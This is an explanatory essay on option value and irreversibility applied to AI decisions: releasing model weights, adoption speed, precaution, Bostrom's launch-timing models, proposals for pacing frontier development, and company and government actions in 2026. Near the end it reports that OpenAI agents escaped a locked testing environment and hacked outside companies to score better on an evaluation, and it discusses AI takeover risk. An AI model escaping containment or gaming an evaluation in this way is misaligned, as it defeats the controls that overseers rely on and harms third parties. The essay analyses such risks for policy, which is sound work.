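Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked when to develop wild land that nobody could restore afterwards. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a planned ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. A common method was to replace each uncertain future benefit with its expected value and approve the project if the total was positive. Henry proved that this method approves too many irreversible projects, even if the planner does not mind risk. A planner who waits a year can use what is learned in the meantime to decide whether to build the road, but one who builds it now cannot bring back the old forest.

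A company faces the same kind of choice when it considers publishing a model's weights, the billions of numbers that the model learned in training. Anyone who downloads them can run the model and strip out its safeguards, and the company cannot recall the copies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that release would bring the public benefits worth 10 a year for two years. There is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, perhaps because it would help people to make biological weapons, and in that case releasing it costs 150, whichever year it happens. Releasing now is worth

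20 − 0.1 × 150 = 5

Now suppose that the company waits a year, learns for certain whether the model is dangerous, and releases it only if it is safe. The first year's benefit is gone, but so is the chance of disaster, and waiting is worth

0.9 × 10 = 9

So the company should wait, even though releasing now would do more good than harm on average.

Quasi-option value is the extra value of keeping a choice open that comes from being able to act on what one learns meanwhile. To find it, compare two companies that both wait. The first learns nothing, so a year later it can either release, which is now worth 10 − 15 = −5, or never release, which is worth 0. It never releases. The second learns the truth, and its position is worth 9. The quasi-option value is therefore 9 − 0 = 9. In general, with E for the expected value,

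quasi-option value = E[max(release, withhold)] − max(E[release], E[withhold])

In the first term, the company learns which case it is in and then picks the better action. In the second, it has to pick one action for all cases. The first term is therefore never smaller than the second, so the prospect of learning never lowers the value of waiting.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck brought the idea to a wide audience in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* points out that most business investments fit the theory, because firms usually cannot get the money back but can delay spending it. The opportunity to invest resembles a call option, which is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, and a firm that invests gives up its option. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a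 simple example of a factory that makes one widget a year forever. The factory costs 1,500 and a widget sells for 150 this year. From next year the price will be permanently either 225 or 75, with equal probability, and the discount rate is 10%. Building now has an expected net present value of 150, compared with about 443 for waiting a year and building only if the price rises.

Quasi-option value differs from Dixit and Pindyck's option value, although Fisher treated them as the same. Traeger's *What's the Option?* (2013) shows that quasi-option value measures what learning is worth to someone who has already decided to wait, while Dixit and Pindyck's measures how much better waiting is than the best choice available without waiting. In the open-weights example, quasi-option value is 9 and Dixit and Pindyck's is 4. The company should release now only if the 5 from immediate release exceeds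 the full value of waiting, which is 9. Comparing the 5 with the 4 would wrongly favor immediate release, because the 5 has already been subtracted to get the 4.

### How good the tests have to be

No test of an AI model is perfect. If testers catch a dangerous model only a fraction q of the time, there is a 0.1 × (1 − q) chance that the company waits a year and then releases a dangerous model anyway, which gives 10 − 150 = −140. Waiting is then worth

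9 − 14(1 − q)

This exceeds 5 only if q is above about 71%. If the tests catch only half of dangerous models, waiting is worth 2, and on these numbers the company would do better to release at once. Waiting is useful only if the company learns from it. A delay during which nobody runs tests, or runs only tests that a dangerous model would pass, loses a year of benefits without helping the company tell whether the model is dangerous. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, makes the same point in its chapter on quasi-option value, which treats the opportunity to learn as a separate condition alongside uncertainty and irreversibility.

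False alarms matter less here. If the tests caught every dangerous model, they could wrongly flag up to 44% of safe ones before waiting lost its advantage.

The company must also be able to act on a bad result. If it has promised investors a release date and will publish regardless of what the testers find, the delay is worth −5. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, cites a warning from business strategy research that a sequence of decisions contains a real option only if the later choice is still open. A ministry that dismisses its staff during a "trial" of AI systems has the same problem, because it can no longer refuse the systems when the trial ends.

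The required accuracy rises steeply with the damage. If the damage is 150, a model that has passed the tests is worth releasing in the second year if q is above 36%. If the damage were 10,000, q would have to be above 99.1%, and immediate release could not be justified. For a harm on the scale of extinction, hardly any test is good enough on its own, and the company would also need some understanding of why the model is safe.

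People can also use the year to prepare. Suppose nobody learns anything more about the model, but hospitals stock vaccines and software firms fix their vulnerabilities. Delay is then worthwhile if these defences cut the damage from 150 to below 50. A reduction that large would be hard to achieve in a year, though some defences might be enough against a particular threat.

The company could also offer a trial while it tests the model, running it on its own computers and letting people send requests to it. It could end the trial at any time. Suppose the trial brings 6 in the first year instead of 10, and a dangerous model would do damage of 20 before the company cut off access. After subtracting expected damage of 2, the trial year is worth 6 − 2 = 4, added to the value of waiting. Testing with a trial then beats immediate release if q is above 43%, and is worth 13 if the tests are perfect.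 The trial may not show what people would do after removing the model's safeguards, because the company only sees how they use it with the safeguards in place.

Tewari, a venture investor, models a firm that buys AI and chooses between full deployment, a pilot and waiting. The pilot beats waiting exactly when the value of the skills it builds exceeds its cost. Rapid progress can justify delaying full deployment, because a system installed today may gain only part of next year's improvement. The model covers profits and leaves out harm to anyone else, but the result about pilots applies to public decisions with little change.

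### When waiting also closes doors

So far, the only loss from waiting has been a year's benefit. In practice, delay can also do permanent damage. If the model would have helped doctors treat patients, some of those patients will die during the year. Sunstein (2008) observes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that time runs in one direction, so any loss is in a sense irreversible.

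Some losses from waiting accumulate, while others remove a choice. Deaths during the delay are permanent, but the analyst can count them in the 10 that the company gives up by waiting. They strengthen the case for immediate release without changing the method. The method does have to change if the company may lose the chance to make a useful release while it waits. Suppose there is a chance w that users will have settled on a foreign competitor's model by next year, so that release would no longer do any good. With perfect tests, waiting is worth 9(1 − w), and immediate release is better if w is above 44%.

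A competitor also weakens the case for waiting. If a rival is about to publish an equivalent model, the public will get the benefits and the danger whatever the company does, so a year of testing would bring the public almost no benefit and little harm. The company may lose customers, which is often what people mean when they say delay is too costly. A government should give that loss less weight than the company does, unless the rival would use its lead to do harm.

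With international agreements, it can be better to act early than to wait. Countries may be willing to limit frontier AI only while none of them is far ahead. A government that waits for firm evidence of danger before negotiating may find that the leading country no longer has a reason to sign. If the treaty allows members to withdraw, the irreversible step is waiting, not signing. The theory favours whichever option leaves more choices open, which in this case is acting early.

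*Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* treats reversibility as a matter of degree, which depends on how much an action's effects would fade by themselves and how much people could reverse them if they tried. Delay gradually shrinks the benefits of acting and sometimes removes the chance to act. Waiting is worthwhile only if the decision-maker expects to choose better later or expects the action to become more beneficial.

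Regulators who delay a decision can cause others to delay theirs. Pindyck notes that irreversible investment is especially sensitive to uncertainty, so a government that wants firms to invest may achieve more with stable, credible rules than with tax breaks. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability. Some of the lost inventions may have been unsafe, but uncertainty about whether a rule will be introduced hurts even firms that would comply with it.

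### When better information favours less caution

Arrow and Fisher's result holds for all-or-nothing choices, and publishing a model's weights is close to one. Many other decisions about AI are about how much to do, such as how many public offices to automate this year. For these decisions, Larry Epstein showed in 1980 that the prospect of better information can justify either more or less caution today.

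Suppose each automated office adds to the damage if the systems turn out to be harmful. A government that will learn next year whether they are harmful can cut back then, so it has less need to hold back now. But the more offices it has automated, the deeper it would have to cut after bad news, which is a reason to go slowly. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) worked out which effect is stronger when damage depends on accumulated use, as with greenhouse gases. They compared two societies that face the same risk and differ only in how much their scientists will discover.

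Better information justifies less use today only if people's prudence is more than twice their aversion to risk. Prudence here means how strongly people save more when their future income becomes less certain. With the standard utility function, whose η is the one in the Ramsey formula, risk aversion at consumption c is η/c and prudence is (η + 1)/c. The condition becomes

η + 1 > 2η, or η < 1

Most estimates of η are above 1, and at those values, expecting science to settle the question is a reason to use more of the suspect technology now. The risk itself is still a reason for restraint, because this result covers only the effect of expecting to learn more about it.

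Irreversibility may also matter less than it appears. People cannot easily remove carbon dioxide from the air, but Gollier and colleagues point out that this limits later choices only if people would one day want negative emissions. Until then, they can respond to bad news by emitting less. Alistair and David Ulph found in 1997 that even a simple model of global warming fails to meet Epstein's conditions. In their calculations, the prospect of learning usually justified smaller initial emissions cuts. Gollier and Treich (2012), in *Option Value and Precaution*, conclude that option value alone gives the case for early precaution "a weak economic basis".

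Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) argue in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* that the conditions Gollier and colleagues found are sufficient for the irreversibility effect but not necessary. They describe the real exceptions to the original rule as rather special and probably unimportant in practice. The dispute is about functional forms that nobody has measured for AI, so neither side's general conclusion helps a government much. A government does better to ask whether it could really scale back a use of AI next year. If it could, the hope of better information is a poor reason to hold back today. If staff, records or safeguards would be gone by then, each expansion is a small irreversible step and the original rule applies.

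### Two models of learning about AI's harms

Economists have reached opposite conclusions about AI from very similar starting points. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy whose sectors can each switch from an old technology to a new one with faster productivity growth. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, the damage in each sector that has adopted it is proportional to the technology's power, and some of those sectors cannot switch back. Their example is schools, which might be unable to give up language models even after it became clear that pupils were learning less.

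Nobody knows at first whether there will be a disaster, but each year without one makes it less likely that one is still to come. In the main example, the initial chance of a disaster is 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. If none has occurred, the chance that one is still to come falls to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and half the sectors that have adopted the technology cannot give it up.

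On these figures, the best plan is to adopt the new technology very slowly at first and faster later, starting with the sectors where damage would be smallest. If the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, against 2% for the old one, the formula implies that no sector should adopt it for about 18 years and that all should have it after about 40. If it grows at 3.8%, the first sectors should adopt it after about nine years, but the last should wait almost 60. Faster growth delays the later stages of adoption because more powerful technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and because a few years' delay loses little of the total benefit when most of it lies far in the future. If the potential damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth speeds up adoption instead.

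Part of this slowness comes from assuming that the two technologies are equally productive at the start, so early delay sacrifices no output. At the initial 20% chance of disaster, the safest sector should adopt immediately if the new technology is already more than 25% more productive. AI has plausibly passed that mark in some kinds of work, such as programming, so the figures of 40 and 60 years are best read as illustrations. The finding that private firms adopt too quickly is more robust, because it assumes only that they don't bear all the damage they cause. Acemoglu and Lensman note that firms in different sectors may even adopt in the wrong order. For example, pervasive disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. A single tax on all AI use cannot correct the order, but banning AI in the most dangerous sectors until a set date can improve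 outcomes.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans 2024, published in *Economic Policy* in 2025) changes one assumption in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, that society learns about harms as time passes even if nobody uses the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning" and asks what happens if people learn only by using the technology. His model has two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out after the first period equals the share of possible uses in which people have adopted it, so only full adoption is certain to reveal whether AI is harmful.

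The table applies this model to a case in which each use brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if AI is harmful, also does damage of 5. It ignores discounting. In the last column, a laboratory has a 50% chance of detecting harmful AI during the first period. Each entry is the best share of uses to adopt in the first period.

| Chance that AI is harmful | Nobody can learn | Learning by use, reversible | Learning by use, irreversible | Lab learning, irreversible |
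|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 15% | 100% | 100% | 71% | 0% |
| 22% | 0% | 100% | 44% | 0% |
| 30% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If adopting a technology is reversible, adopting it everywhere at once is worthwhile even at a 30% chance of harm, because one bad period would reveal the harm and everyone could then stop. If adoption is irreversible, an optimist should adopt less than if it were reversible, while a mild pessimist should still adopt to some extent in order to learn. At a 15% chance of irreversible harm, a planner should wait if they can rely on a laboratory to learn about the risk, but should adopt in most places if they can learn only from use.

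Each assumption fits some harms better than others. Testers in a laboratory can find out whether a model will explain how to make a nerve agent by asking it, but they can't find out how ten years of AI tutoring will affect children's motivation. Gans gives damage to education, misinformation and job loss as examples of harms that depend on how people adapt. Drug trials work because a drug acts on a patient in much the same way inside and outside the trial, but many social effects of AI would differ between a trial and wider use.

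Gans's argument is much weaker for the largest risks. The planner in the model survives the first period and uses what was learned, which nobody could do after an existential catastrophe. Gans largely sets such risks aside and concentrates on harms like those of earlier information technology. Even for ordinary harms, full adoption risks unnecessary damage if a small trial would reveal nearly as much. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), a newspaper-style article, Gans recommends small-scale experiments while people can still limit the damage, which is more cautious than the model's extreme results. Acemoglu and Lensman likewise suggest further research on trying the technology in a few sectors. The two models lead to different conclusions about general adoption, but neither provides a reason to skip a small, reversible trial.

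### Precaution and cost-benefit analysis

Laws and treaties often deal with irreversible harm through the precautionary principle. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, says that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein regards this as a weak but sensible version of the principle (*The Paralyzing Principle*, 2002). In the open-weights example, it means that nobody may dismiss the danger merely because it is only 10% likely, but whether the company should wait still depends on whether waiting is cost-effective.

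In its strong form, the principle forbids an activity until somebody has shown that it is safe. The 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems came close to this when it asked for systems that are "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". If that means 99.9% certainty, tests would have to catch more than 99.1% of dangerous models before the company could publish. If tests catch 95%, a model that passes still has about a 0.6% chance of being dangerous, so the company would have to withhold it, even though testing and then publishing is worth 8.3. The strong form also doesn't settle what to do if withholding the model might lead to deaths, because nobody can show that withholding it is safe either.

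Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, proposes two narrower principles. If a harm is irreversible and regulators do not know how large or how likely it is, they should give up some benefit now to keep the option of preventing it later. In the example, the company would give up the first year's benefit. Where the numbers are known, this is the calculation Arrow and Fisher recommended, and the company should wait the year if the tests are good enough. Sunstein also recognises a second sense of irreversibility, the loss of something unique, such as a species, that no amount of money could replace. Option value does not capture that loss, so an analyst has to count it as part of the damage.

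The other principle calls for special precautions against the worst case when an outcome could be catastrophic. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) gives three grounds for it. People sometimes fail to grasp how large the expected loss from a catastrophe is. Politicians put off precautions whose costs come now and whose benefits come much later. Sometimes nobody can put a probability on the worst case. One rough way to apply the principle is to count the damage double, at 300, as in the last row of the table.

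| Rule | Tests catch 95% of dangerous models | Tests catch 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit analysis, now or never | Release now | Release now |
| Cost-benefit analysis that counts the option to wait | Test for a year, release if the model passes | Release now |
| Strong precautionary principle | Withhold | Withhold |
| Catastrophic-harm principle, damage counted double | Test for a year, release if the model passes | Withhold |

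Careful cost-benefit analysis and Sunstein's principles agree when the tests are good but disagree when they are poor. In that case, the answer depends on how far one trusts the figure of 150. An analyst who doubts that figure should put the doubt into the numbers, where others can challenge it, instead of adding a general preference for caution at the end. The same applies to doubts about the 10% chance of danger. Suppose that experts put this chance anywhere between 1% and 30%, and that the tests are perfect. If 1% is right, releasing now is worth 18.5 and waiting 9.9, so waiting is worse by 8.6. If 30% is right, releasing now is worth −25 and waiting 7, so waiting is better by 32. A company that could not choose between the experts would still have a good reason to test for a year.

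## How fast to let frontier AI advance

A company can spend a year testing one model while it and its rivals go on building stronger ones. The speed of development determines how long anyone has to run tests, pass laws or change course. Pacing means deliberately slowing gains in frontier AI capability so that safety work and public decisions can keep up. In 2026, whether to do this became the main open decision about AI and the long-run future, when the heads of several leading companies spoke in favour of pacing. Whether it would make people safer depends on how the risk builds up and on how they would use the extra time.

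### Adding up the risk

Monthly hazard rates add up to a cumulative hazard H, and the probability that the catastrophe happens at some point in the period is

1 − e^(−H)

At a hazard of 1% a month for a year, H is 0.12 and the probability is about 11%. A probability of 75% corresponds to an H of 1.386. Halving that H lowers the probability to 50%, so a measure that halves the hazard in every month cuts a 75% risk by only a third.

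In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk. State risk grows with time, for instance while a company keeps running a model that might act against its developers' intentions. Step risk comes with each advance, such as training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and does not depend on how long the advance takes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2026) make the same distinction.

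Suppose, with invented numbers, that running today's models carries a hazard of 1% a month, and that advancing from them to advanced AI adds 0.2 to the cumulative hazard H at any speed. If the advance takes one year, H is 0.32 and the probability of catastrophe is 27%. If it takes two years, H is 0.44 and the probability is 36%, so slowing down by itself raises the risk. But if researchers use the extra year to halve both hazards, H falls to 0.22 and the probability to 20%.

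### Bostrom's case for moving quickly

Waiting also costs lives, because about 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise prove fatal. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence held everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Suppose a launch kills everyone with probability x. Launching now, as opposed to never, raises life expectancy if

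(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. The threshold depends heavily on the promised lifespan. If success added only 20 years, it would fall to 33%.

Few people propose never building such systems, so Bostrom's later models ask how long to wait while safety improves. Let p be the risk of launching today, r the rate at which safety work reduces it, m₀ the present death rate of 2.5% a year and m₁ the death rate after a successful launch, about 0.07%. The delay that maximises life expectancy is

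t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. The table applies it.

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | no delay | no delay | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | no delay | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | no delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years | 2 years |

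The best delay is short when safety improves very fast, because the work is soon done, and usually also when it improves very slowly, because waiting achieves little. The formula also implies that, whenever some delay is worthwhile, the right time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), regardless of the initial risk. If safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, that threshold is 19%.

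Discounting later years of life lengthens these delays, as does assuming that people value the thousandth year less than the fortieth. A better quality of life after the launch usually shortens them.

Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety improves steadily. Before a sufficiently capable system exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once they have it, they can probe it directly and use it to help with the research, so Bostrom expects very rapid safety progress for weeks or months, then fairly fast progress for about a year, then a long slowdown. In most of these scenarios, it is best to pause for a few months to a few years between building the system and deploying it widely. It is often best to speed up before that, to reach the productive period sooner. Bostrom summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In a further version, developers keep testing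 the system and launch sooner if it passes, which does better than any fixed launch date because waiting to learn has value.

Bostrom does not recommend this as policy, and lists many ways a pause could backfire. A premature pause might discredit later ones. Development might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes, and the system for enforcing a global ban might push the world towards totalitarianism. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, developers could make a sudden leap when it ended.

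### Objections to counting only the living

Bostrom's analysis leaves out future generations because he adopts a person-affecting view and leaves the impersonal one for later work. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds this alarming from a founder of longtermism. He suspects that policymakers will take the conclusions as advice while Bostrom can deny having given any. He also objects that most people care about more than their own years of healthy life, and would refuse a large risk of extinction in return for living to 1,000. He thinks nobody should take such a risk without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, a condition Bostrom does not discuss.

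Other critics object to maximising average life expectancy. Bostrom notes that the risk could represent either the chance that everyone dies or the share of humanity that dies. On the second reading, killing 97% of people now so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years slightly raises average life expectancy. Hardly anyone would accept this, which suggests that average life expectancy is the wrong thing to maximise. Critics also point out that the models treat death as the worst outcome, although a permanent tyranny could be worse, and that medicine might extend lives without superintelligence.

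Bostrom has replied that the person-affecting view may not be correct but could be part of a more plausible mixture of views, so its implications are worth working out. He adds that governments in practice come closer to serving their living citizens than to serving everyone who might ever live. He also argues that people who would prefer to wait for their grandchildren's sake are balanced by people who would prefer to hurry for their parents' sake. He agrees that better longevity medicine would justify a longer wait.

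These replies defend the paper as philosophy, but a government still couldn't use its delays, because they change so much depending on which people are counted. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, compared the risk of launching with the background risk to humanity's survival. On that approach, ordinary deaths during the wait don't count, and humanity should launch when another year of safety work would reduce the launch risk by no more than that year's existential risk from everything else. Suppose the launch risk is 20% today and falls by a tenth each year, and other existential risks come to 0.1% a year. The best delay is then 29 years, with a launch risk of just under 1%, whereas Bostrom's formula gives a delay of eight months and a launch risk of 19%.

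Intermediate views imply an intermediate delay and level of risk. One reader asked what would happen if people gave up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. In the same example, they would wait almost 11 years and launch at a risk of about 6%. Even the impersonal view need not forbid all risk, since Binder's own results show that it is surprisingly easy for a gamble of a few per cent to be rational for humanity.

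### Four ways to slow down

Someone who wants to slow development must decide what to restrict. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed four options for the US government in *How to pace the US frontier*. The first is a temporary halt to improving frontier models, which the government could enforce by requiring companies to spend all their computing power on serving customers. The second would reserve shares of computing power for particular uses, for example 70% for customers and 25% for safety research. Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from work on capabilities, so companies would have to publish the results of any research done with the safety share. A company that passed off capabilities work as safety research would then be helping its competitors.

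A third option would let companies use only models at least nine months old to do AI research. The fourth, which the group prefers if a government can carry it out well, would limit risk directly. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the existential risk each company poses, and the government might cap it at 1% a month. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The proposed limit is roughly 14,000 times as high per hour, and the event would be far worse. The group admits that companies would press the assessors for low estimates and that a hostile government could use high estimates to punish a company it disliked.

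The group's worked example covers the period from AI that fully automates programming to AI that beats top experts at almost everything. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of irreversible AI takeover. A risk limit lowers that to about 40%. The United States could accept the resulting delay because China, although only four to eight months behind, would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods.

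### Whether a risk limit and a deadline are compatible

A government that adopted this plan would be promising to keep risk below a ceiling and to limit delay. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows that the government may be unable to keep both promises, because nobody knows how productive safety research is.

In Gan's model, a laboratory's computing power doubles every six months, and the laboratory divides it between customers, capabilities research and safety research. Knowledge from safety research accumulates and reduces the hazard of every later model, both the part that comes from time passing and the part that comes from advances in capabilities. Most of the numbers come from the AI Futures Project's example. At full speed, the hazard rate rises from about 0.005 a month at the start to 1.2 a month at the end (a rate, unlike a probability, can exceed 1), and three-quarters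 of the danger falls in the last three months.

The test for compatibility takes four steps:

1. Without any safety knowledge, merely operating the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month. The ceiling is 0.0492, so researchers must reduce the hazard by a factor of about 57, or 5.8 halvings.
2. If the laboratory devoted everything to safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months. The work therefore needs at least 17.2 months.
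3. Development takes 18 months at full speed and the deadline allows 12 more, which makes 30 months available.
4. Since 17.2/30 is 0.57, no plan can keep both promises if safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes.

Passing this test does not guarantee success, because a laboratory that spends all 30 months on safety never builds the final model. Gan therefore constructs a plan in which the laboratory does only safety research for the first year. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so it can repeat the full-speed development path with an eighth of its capacity instead of half, and use the rest for safety. The laboratory keeps both promises under this plan if productivity is at least 0.69 of the assumed value. Gan leaves the question open for values between 0.57 and 0.69.

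At the assumed productivity, the plan leaves a 2% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. If productivity is 0.69, the plan leaves an 8% risk. Customers would get no service for two and a half years and would lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. If regulators could be sure that productivity was no lower than assumed, they could use a version of the plan that reduces this loss to 4.1% but leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe.

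Gan states that these inputs are judgments, not estimates. The AI Futures Project chose 75% and 40% as an example. Gan then assumed that the second figure described a 12-month pause at the start, and worked backwards to find that a month of safety research at the usual scale would have to remove 8.3% of all later hazard. So 0.57 is a fraction of a number that nobody has measured. The result also depends on early knowledge still protecting much stronger models. If half of that knowledge became useless along the way, the plan would need more productive research than Gan assumes.

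Gan's ceiling also differs slightly from the one the AI Futures Project proposed. Gan's 0.0492 covers the whole industry, or about 1.6% a month for each of three companies, while the proposed 1% each would make 0.03 in total. Using 0.03 in Gan's formulas raises the minimum productivity from 0.57 to 0.64 and the sufficient level from 0.69 to just over 0.75. Even the stricter ceiling is loose, since three companies each running a 1% monthly risk would reach the project's own total of 40% after 17 months and 59% after 30.

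Lower estimates of the danger make both promises easier to keep. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates were 5 to 10%. If the full-speed risk were 10% and the rest of the scenario, including the ceiling, stayed the same, the minimum productivity would fall to about 0.21.

A government could instead fix the shares of computing power and leave risk uncapped. This would make the date of each advance predictable, but the government would lose the certainty about danger that a ceiling provides. Under a ceiling, the date depends on productivity. If productivity is half what Gan's simulation assumes, the ceiling delays development by 25 months, twice what the deadline allows.

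### Early pauses and late ones

Bostrom would pause late, and the AI Futures Project also wants most of the extra time late, when the risk is greater and more capable systems can help with the research. Gan's plan calls for an early pause. The disagreement is mostly about how much stronger models would speed up safety research and how much early safety knowledge would stay useful. In Gan's basic scenario, a year's pause at the start, with research capacity moved to safety, cuts the risk from 75% to 15%, and no later start does better. If stronger models make safety research three times as productive and half of the early knowledge goes out of date, the best pause starts in the tenth month, but it cuts the risk only to 27%, compared with 30% for a pause at the start.

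Waiting too long to pause is a worse mistake. In the basic scenario, a pause that starts after about month 16 raises the risk, because the laboratory spends more time running a model that is already dangerous, and little development is left for the pause to protect. Moving research capacity into safety postpones that turning point by less than a month.

Bostrom's late pause also depends on developers being able to hold a finished system safely while they study it. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its own agents had escaped a locked testing environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two outside companies to score better on a cybersecurity evaluation (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). OpenAI had not released those agents to the public. If a system can do serious damage during testing, much of the risk comes before Bostrom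 would slow down, which strengthens the case for an earlier pause.

Since nobody knows which scenario is right, it seems sensible to let the pace depend on evidence. Gan cites Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), who found that when nobody knows how a technology's dangers will emerge, an adaptive speed limit, which changes as evidence comes in, does best in the worst case. Such a limit requires someone who can measure the danger and an authority willing to tighten the limit when the measured danger is high.

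### Why no company wants to slow down alone

Gan treats the rival as a fixed 12-month deadline. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) and Fudenberg and Koh (2026) instead model races in which rivals act strategically. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, is an earlier model of this type in which teams can give up safety for speed. The danger grows with the number of teams and with how much each hates to lose.

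For example, two companies compete for a prize worth 100, and neither gets anything if there is a catastrophe. If both go slowly, the risk of catastrophe is 5% and they are equally likely to win, so each expects 47.5. If only one goes fast, the risk is 15%, and the fast company wins nine times in ten if there is no catastrophe, so it expects 76.5 and the slow one expects 8.5. If both go fast, the risk is 25%, they are again equally likely to win, and each expects 37.5. Each company does better by going fast whatever the other does, but when both go fast, both are worse off than if they had gone slowly.

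An enforceable agreement or a smaller reward for speed would solve this. If the fast company won only 55% of the time, its expected payoff against a slow rival would be 46.75, less than the 47.5 from going slowly itself, so neither company would gain by racing. The example leaves out the harm to everyone else. That harm gives a government a reason to intervene even where the companies are willing to race.

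### What companies and governments did in 2026

The July break-in changed the debate. Axios reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said it had forced the company to pause model training, and that developers might have to pace progress to give society time to adapt. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training. From September 20 to October 1, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access, according to its November document on managing frontier AI risk. OpenAI itself decided when to start and end each pause.

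On July 28, employees of the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 signed it, including senior executives (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing automated AI research. They argued that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, in a passage reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They wanted the option to slow down but did not ask anyone to use it yet, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they called for neither a stop nor a pause.

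Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like those in the July incident could take over the entire internet. His plan has three steps:

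- Companies give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. In a September letter from the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws had already urged the companies to slow down together.

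At the end of September, President Trump and six AI firms signed an accord on "super intelligence". Its main elements are internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord is voluntary and not legally binding (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). However, the White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026). The United States and China also took steps that month to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help build trust, but it does not limit what either country develops.

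On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days (Parekh, 2026, *AI*).

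None of these measures legally limits the pace of development. The employees made a request, the accord is voluntary, and Anthropic can drop its waiting period at any time. State laws do bind companies, but California's, for example, requires them to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

### Who should decide, and whether to slow down at all

Some people who favour slowing down do not want companies to lead the slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asks why the industry should regulate itself. When Amodei wrote, Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leader can gain from rules that stop its rivals from catching up, whether or not its concern is genuine. This objection is strongest against limits that companies agree among themselves. It is much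 weaker against embedded evaluators, because they make it harder for every company to cheat, including the leader.

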